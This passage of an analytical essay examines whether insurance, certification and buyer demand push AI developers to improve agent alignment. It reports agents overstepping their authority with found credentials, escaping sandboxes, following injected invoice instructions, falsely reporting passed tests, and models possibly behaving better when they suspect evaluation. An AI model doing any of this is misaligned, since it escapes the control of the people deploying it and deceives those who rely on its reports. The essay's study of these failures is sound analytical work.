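The method works only for agents with a narrow job and fixed permissions, because an insurer needs many comparable records. Xu and colleagues don't think insurers can use it to price cover for a general-purpose agent. Such insurance would therefore encourage companies to use agents, but only within tight limits. It might also delay the use of new models, because insurers set the price from past jobs, and a company that switches models may have to build up a new record or pay more until it has one.

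### What a required standard tests

An insurer without such records can ask its clients to meet a standard instead. AIUC published one for agents, called AIUC-1, in 2025. A company that seeks a certificate must let outsiders test its agent at least every three months, including for harmful answers and unsafe tool calls. It must also produce documents, such as a plan for responding to failures and a list of who is responsible for what.

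The paperwork can help, because a company with a plan for failures may stop a faulty agent sooner. But if the company writes the plan without changing the agent, and its insurer later refuses a claim because the company didn't follow the plan, the standard would mainly determine who pays for the damage.

Behavioural tests are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, but they don't necessarily improve the model. They test the whole agent, including its filters and permissions, so a vendor whose agent sometimes deletes files without authority can pass by removing its access to the delete command. The model remains just as likely to exceed its authority elsewhere.

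Tests also miss rare failures. If an agent passes all of 1,000 independent tests, one can be fairly confident that it fails less than 0.3% of the time. An agent that does 100,000 jobs a year could still fail up to 300 times. This assumes that the tests resemble the agent's real work.

How strict the tests are will depend partly on who pays for a failure. Trout argues that insurers are credible certifiers because they lose money when they judge wrongly. That is true of a company that pays the claims itself. A company that earns fees from certificates, or commission on policies that another insurer backs, would lose less from a bad certificate and might gain customers by making the test easier to pass.

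## What buyers pay for and what developers changed

A company that worries about its AI agent can buy a better-behaved model, controls that restrict whatever model it uses, or proof that it took care and a promise that someone else will pay if something goes wrong. Only buying a better-behaved model directly rewards developers for improving alignment-relevant properties. Most of the spending that analysts can identify goes to controls. Developers changed or held back some models in 2026, but customer demand was only one of several likely reasons.

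### Traits, controls and proof

Four model traits matter most to a company that uses agents, and for each one it can buy a control as a partial substitute. If the company later switches to a less trustworthy model, it loses the old model's traits but is still protected by its controls.

| Trait of the model | Example of a failure | Control that partly replaces it | What the control can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
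| Keeps to its granted authority | It finds a password in a file and opens a closed account | Narrow permissions | Access that nobody knew the agent could get |
| Resists hostile instructions hidden in content | An invoice contains text telling it to change a supplier's bank details, and it does | Filters, and approval for payments | Wording that the filter doesn't recognise |
| Accepts interruption | It carries on after a user tells it to stop | Cancelling the agent's access | Damage already done, or access through another account |
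| Reports truthfully | It claims that all tests passed but skipped three | Logs of its actions | Anything that nobody compares with the log |

Buyers can pay to prove or transfer responsibility through indemnities, insurance and certificates such as AIUC-1. Some purchases provide both evidence and control. A log, for example, can help an engineer find a fault and a lawyer establish who approved the action. A company that reads its logs every week is using them as a control, but one that only stores them in case of a lawsuit is mostly buying evidence.

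### What 150 buyers told Okta

For Okta's *Survey* (2026), the research firm AlphaSights questioned 150 IT and security decision-makers. Their most common concerns about agents were leaked data (83%) and too much access (80%). Too much access is a fault in a company's settings, and even a perfectly obedient agent can have it. Data can leak because permissions are loose or because a model follows hidden instructions.

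Respondents were much more likely to report security concerns than to firmly require controls for agents. Sixty-nine percent said security concerns were slowing the adoption of agents, but only 17% said controls for agents would be a significant requirement when they renewed their most expensive software. Another 59% expected such controls to have a strong positive influence on their decision, and 22% expected a moderate one. Okta adds these up to 98%, but only the 17%, about 26 people, described anything close to a condition of purchase, and no respondent had to say how much they would pay.

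It is also unclear what some respondents were judging. Okta reports that agent controls in general are a requirement or a strong influence for 76% of respondents, and it reports the same 76% for Cross App Access, a protocol it promotes. The protocol lets a company approve, narrow and cancel an agent's access to its applications. When respondents ranked the protocol's benefits, minimum access had the highest average rank. They chose central control of connections most often, followed by better audit trails.

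The protocol doesn't change models, so none of those benefits is a model trait. The ranking is therefore good evidence that buyers like controls, but it can't show whether they would prefer a model that needs fewer of them. Companies that make business applications also face most of the demand, and they can meet it by supporting narrower permissions, without help from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Where the money goes

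Gartner (2026) forecasts that spending on securing AI will reach almost $4.8 billion in 2027, up 68.7% from 2026, which implies about $2.8 billion in 2026. It divides the market into four main areas:

- **AI application security** protects AI systems from attack and is the largest area, at $851 million in 2027.
- **AI usage control** restricts how people use AI tools. It comes second at $749 million and is growing fastest, by 73%.
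- **AI gateways** inspect the traffic between a company's software and its AI models, and are growing by 70.9%.
- **AI governance platforms** help companies keep track of their AI systems and apply their policies to them.

These areas consist of controls and record-keeping, so a company can spend money on all of them and keep the same model. If no other area exceeds $749 million, the four together come to at most about $3.1 billion, which is less than Gartner's total. Either Gartner is also counting other products or one of its figures is wrong, so the total is a rough guide at best.

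Either way, the market for securing AI is small. Gartner expects total AI spending of $4 trillion in 2027, and securing AI would be about 0.12% of that. Most of the total pays for infrastructure such as servers, though, so what businesses spend on using AI is a fairer comparison. Menlo Ventures put that at $177 billion in 2026, and the $2.8 billion for securing AI is 1.6% of it. Gartner expects total AI spending to rise by 47.5% in 2027, and spending on securing AI is growing faster.

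Companies can care a lot about control even if the market for controls is small. Read-only access may cost nothing to set up, and the hours employees spend reviewing an agent's work are counted in payroll. Spending on better model behaviour is even harder to see, because it is part of the model's price. A bank that chooses an expensive model because it trusts the model's behaviour is billed for tokens, just like a bank that chooses the same model for its coding skill. Separating the two motives would require comparing sales of models with similar prices and abilities but different behaviour.

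Acquisitions have followed a similar pattern. In September 2025, the security company Check Point announced that it would buy Lakera, whose software detects hostile instructions aimed at language models. That July, Palo Alto Networks had announced a much larger deal, to buy CyberArk for about $25 billion. CyberArk manages access for people and machines of all kinds, so its price is a poor measure of demand for tools that control agents. Gartner expects large security companies to buy more start-ups in application security and usage control.

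After the break-ins of summer 2026 showed that models could exceed their authority, much of the advice to companies was to buy or build controls. *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) reports that security advisers warn businesses not to rely on AI providers' built-in safeguards. "We can't necessarily expect them to police themselves," said Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security. Another firm already sells a service that finds a company's agents, sets up their identities and collects their logs.

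These advisers earn money from such work, but their advice is reasonable because a company can quickly narrow an agent's permissions but can't retrain the model. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes similar advice from Amazon Web Services, which interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations. Amazon recommends setting security limits outside the agent because agents "can misinterpret or work around embedded rules".

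Companies that follow this advice have less reason to pay extra for a model that obeys its instructions. The Brazilian bank Bradesco, for example, assigns each AI project a risk level and a set of controls based on whether it involves personal data, whether it runs live and whether a person must stay involved. These criteria concern the task, so a more obedient model wouldn't help a customer through the process.

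### When approval is a real check

Like the six government agencies, Amazon Web Services recommends widening an agent's autonomy in stages, starting with human approval. Its report compares this to a new employee's probation. As with probation, this approach is useful only if somebody checks the work.

Suppose the bookkeeping firm's agent proposes 200 deletions a week, one of which is wrong (both figures are invented). An employee who spends five minutes checking each proposal against the bank records needs nearly 17 hours, while one who just clicks "approve" needs a few minutes. Either way, the record shows a name, a time and a decision. If the firm's customers or insurer ask only for that record, the firm has little reason to pay for the 17 hours.

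When an AI agent deletes the wrong data, the firm can blame whoever approved the deletion, even if that person never had time to check it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here, the person nearest to the automated system may absorb the blame, which protects the system and its maker instead.

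An approver can act as a real check only with evidence that doesn't come from the agent, enough time to read it, and freedom to refuse without being penalized for a missed deadline. A company can test how well an approver catches mistakes by planting some among the requests, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. An approver who catches only one planted mistake in ten, rather than nine, prevents little harm and mostly gives the company a name to put on the record.

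Pez Nikpour of the consulting firm Slalom told Alspach that companies need to know whom to hold accountable when an agent fails. Naming an owner only settles who takes the blame afterwards unless that person can also reduce the agent's permissions or switch it off. Someone with those powers has a reason to use them before anything goes wrong.

Approval also works much better when the model reports its actions truthfully, so a company can't fully replace truthful reporting with approval. Approvers often read the agent's own description of what it is about to do, and even a careful approver could allow an agent to delete three years of records if it described this as "removing duplicates".

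### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was highly deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on tests of staying within its authorised scope and of reporting its actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

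Business customers have good reason to want these traits, and OpenAI had intended the model for its coding agent Codex as well as for ChatGPT. But customers also wanted the improvements the new model was supposed to bring. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that observers expected the model to improve especially at handling tasks without human help. An agent that rarely stops to ask saves its user time but has more opportunities to exceed its authority. Demand for agents therefore pushed OpenAI both toward these traits and toward greater autonomy.

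Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that some users responded to the decision by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, though they may not be the people who sign large business contracts. The decision also came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, an awkward time to have no new model. Jackson also sees signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

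Reputation was probably a stronger reason not to release the model. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Jackson writes that its agents had also accessed Australian government medical data, which the company apparently didn't report to officials for weeks. Releasing a model that deceived its users would have made this record worse. Regulation seems a weaker explanation, because Jackson's main complaint is that governments had no system for deciding whether such a model was safe to release.

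The most direct explanation is that the model failed OpenAI's own tests. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well as for users, and business customers have no say over what happens inside the company. OpenAI may have written its tests partly with those customers in mind.

The standard was not very high, though. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models, sometimes creating fake identities to deceive software developers. OpenAI also planned to keep building on the shelved model's foundations, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Shelving the model cost OpenAI perhaps a month of sales, which doesn't show that the company would give up a profitable model for good.

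### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house AI models on September 14, 2026. According to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026), models must work within the bounds that operators (the businesses deploying them) set, and must not expand their goals. They must accept correction and shutdown by authorised people, keep their reasoning visible and not hide their actions. Any other agents they pass work to must follow limits at least as strict.

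Under Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI, any violation counts as a failure, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). A bookkeeping agent that used a forbidden password to finish the accounts would fail, even if the accounts were perfect. The code puts human control above completing the task, which is close to what a cautious company would ask for.

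The timing of Microsoft's draft code of conduct and the concern behind it suggest that buyers were not the main reason for it. Microsoft had worked on the draft for five to six months, so it started well before the summer's break-ins. Its stated concern is superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at most tasks. MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026) quotes Microsoft as calling the control of such systems "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced".

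The code also forbids models from assisting with cyberattacks, and operators can't override that ban. The ban mainly protects outsiders, and few buyers would pay for a limit on their own use. It may help Microsoft's reputation or prepare the company for regulation. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires that people can oversee and stop high-risk AI systems, and those duties begin to apply in December 2027.

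Commercial motives may still have influenced the parts about operators. Microsoft sells mostly to organisations, and a promise that its models respect a customer's limits is useful in selling to them. The code is still only a draft, which Microsoft opened to six weeks of public comment. The company plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code covers only Microsoft's own models, but the company also sells products built on other developers' models.

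### Anthropic's sandbox test

Anthropic has the clearest evidence of a change in a model's behaviour. It gave its models tasks in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened so that they could escape. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, also had a low rate, at 3.3%.

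Even 3.1% would be alarming in ordinary office work. But the scenarios deliberately tempted the models, and a company with a properly closed sandbox should see such behaviour less often. Ordinary customers also get the improvement, because Anthropic sells the same model, with stronger safeguards, as Fable 5.2.

Anthropic had several reasons to work on this trait. Mythos 5 had taken part in the break-ins, and Anthropic had publicly judged the models' behaviour there to be misaligned. Using credentials from outside a sandbox is a small version of the same fault, so Anthropic's reputation and safety policy both gave it reason to act. Anthropic also earns most of its revenue from businesses, so their opinion probably played a part. The test results can't show how much each reason mattered.

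Showing that buyers caused a change would take more specific evidence, such as a large customer saying it refused to renew until a model passed a certain test, or sales moving towards better-behaved models after independent testers published results. Ramp's figures show no such movement away from OpenAI, despite break-ins over the summer and a shelved model.

The best-documented effect of business customers is that Anthropic delayed making its automatic reviewer the default for Enterprise customers. Their administrators could see this control and would have objected if it had changed without warning. They can't inspect a model's tendency to exceed its authority the way they can inspect a setting.

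### Quality that buyers can't see

George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) that good products can disappear from a market if buyers can't recognise them. His main example was the used car market, where sellers know more than buyers about the cars' faults.

Suppose a well-behaved agent costs $80,000 a year to supply and is worth $100,000 to a company, while a careless one costs $30,000 and is worth $40,000 (all invented figures). If half the agents on sale are well-behaved and nobody can tell which, a company will pay at most the average value, $70,000. That doesn't cover the cost of a well-behaved agent, so its supplier withdraws, even though companies would have paid enough for it if they could identify it. Buyers then expect only careless agents and pay at most $40,000.

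If at least two-thirds of the agents were well-behaved, buyers would pay $80,000 or more and the good suppliers could stay in the market. But each supplier could then save $50,000 by taking less care and would keep its customers until the failures became known.

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, applied Akerlof's argument to software in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Buyers can't easily tell secure software from insecure software, so they won't pay much more for secure software, and suppliers gain more by getting to market first. Certificates don't necessarily help because, as Anderson pointed out, a supplier that pays for its own security evaluation can look for the most lenient evaluator. Companies that certify agents face the same temptation.

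AI models differ from used cars in ways that help buyers. Companies pay for them every month, a few large developers have reputations to protect, and bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute publish independent tests. A company can also learn from its own experience, but mostly about common failures. The table assumes that a company's agent does 5,000 tasks a year and that failures are independent of each other.

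| How often the model exceeds its authority | Failures expected in a year | Chance that the company has none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task in 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 1 task in 10,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 task in 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% |

The company would soon notice a model that fails once in 1,000 tasks. It would struggle to distinguish a model that fails once in 10,000 tasks from one that fails once in 100,000, because most companies would see no failures from either in a year. A provider whose customers run 100 million tasks could easily tell them apart. In Akerlof's terms, the seller knows the quality and the buyer doesn't. This information gap adds to the underinvestment in Tsoy's model, which occurs even when buyers can see the provider's safety work.

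Market pressure is likely to be weakest for the traits that buyers rarely see in action. An agent that exceeds its authority may leave a trace in a log, but a false report goes unnoticed unless someone compares it with what the agent did. A company won't learn how its agent responds to hidden instructions until an attacker uses them, or whether the agent accepts interruption until someone tries to stop it.

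### Tests that models recognise

Independent tests are the obvious remedy, but a model may behave differently when it suspects a test, which makes a good score harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Its suspicion was correct in those cases, but considering the possibility doesn't mean that the model changed its behaviour.

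Suppose the model had been equally suspicious in Anthropic's sandbox test, with no suspicion in 4% of scenarios. If it still broke out in 39% of those, they would add only 1.6 percentage points to the overall rate. If it also broke out in 1.6% of the scenarios where it was suspicious, the overall rate would be the published 3.1%. The published improvement is therefore compatible with no improvement when the model thinks its situation is real. There is no evidence that this happened, and the two organisations ran different tests, but a buyer couldn't rule it out from the 3.1% figure.

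Developers can also improve a score without improving much else. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and co-authors at Anthropic found that training older Claude models on cases like those in a test improved their results on that test but not in separate audits. Teaching a model instead to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though the training cases were very different from the test.

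A buyer who sees only the test score can't tell which kind of training produced it. If narrow training is cheaper and customers reward the score, developers have a reason to train narrowly. Encouragingly, the study also suggests that broader training can work. Buyers would reward broader training more reliably if they used tests that developers hadn't seen and changed those tests often.

### Failures that buyers can see

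A good reply to this pessimism is that some of the failures that annoy customers could also cause severe harm. An agent that finds a password and uses it to finish the accounts does on a small scale what the models did in the summer's break-ins. A developer that fixes this fault to keep its business customers may also make a serious break-in less likely.

Redwood Research attributed the attack on Hugging Face to agents chasing a high score, which gives this reply some support. Agents can also pursue tasks recklessly in ordinary work, where a customer may notice and complain. Customers and developers also share a need for honest reports, since a developer needs them from its own research agents as much as a bank does from its bookkeeping agent.

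The overlap is incomplete, however. Customers notice damage to their own systems first, so they might accept an agent that respects its owner's limits but ignores other people's. They may also solve the problem with a control. Once the bookkeeping firm has removed its agent's permission to delete, it stops seeing the fault and complaining about it, but the same model may still have that permission elsewhere. Cautious buyers who rely heavily on controls can therefore keep developers from seeing failures that would have led to better training.

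Market pressure would work worst on a model that behaved well only when it detected signs that it was being watched. The model would pass buyers' tests and satisfy them, so its developer would still win contracts. Buyers' complaints would not correct the problem, and developers would have to find it through their own research.

The reply is therefore strongest for reckless agents and weakest for deceptive ones. Buyers can make it apply to more cases by looking at more of what their agents do. They could compare a sample of agents' reports with the logs, report blocked attempts to providers, and pay for secret tests. A group of banks could share the cost of such tests, but a bank that paid alone would also improve the models its rivals use.
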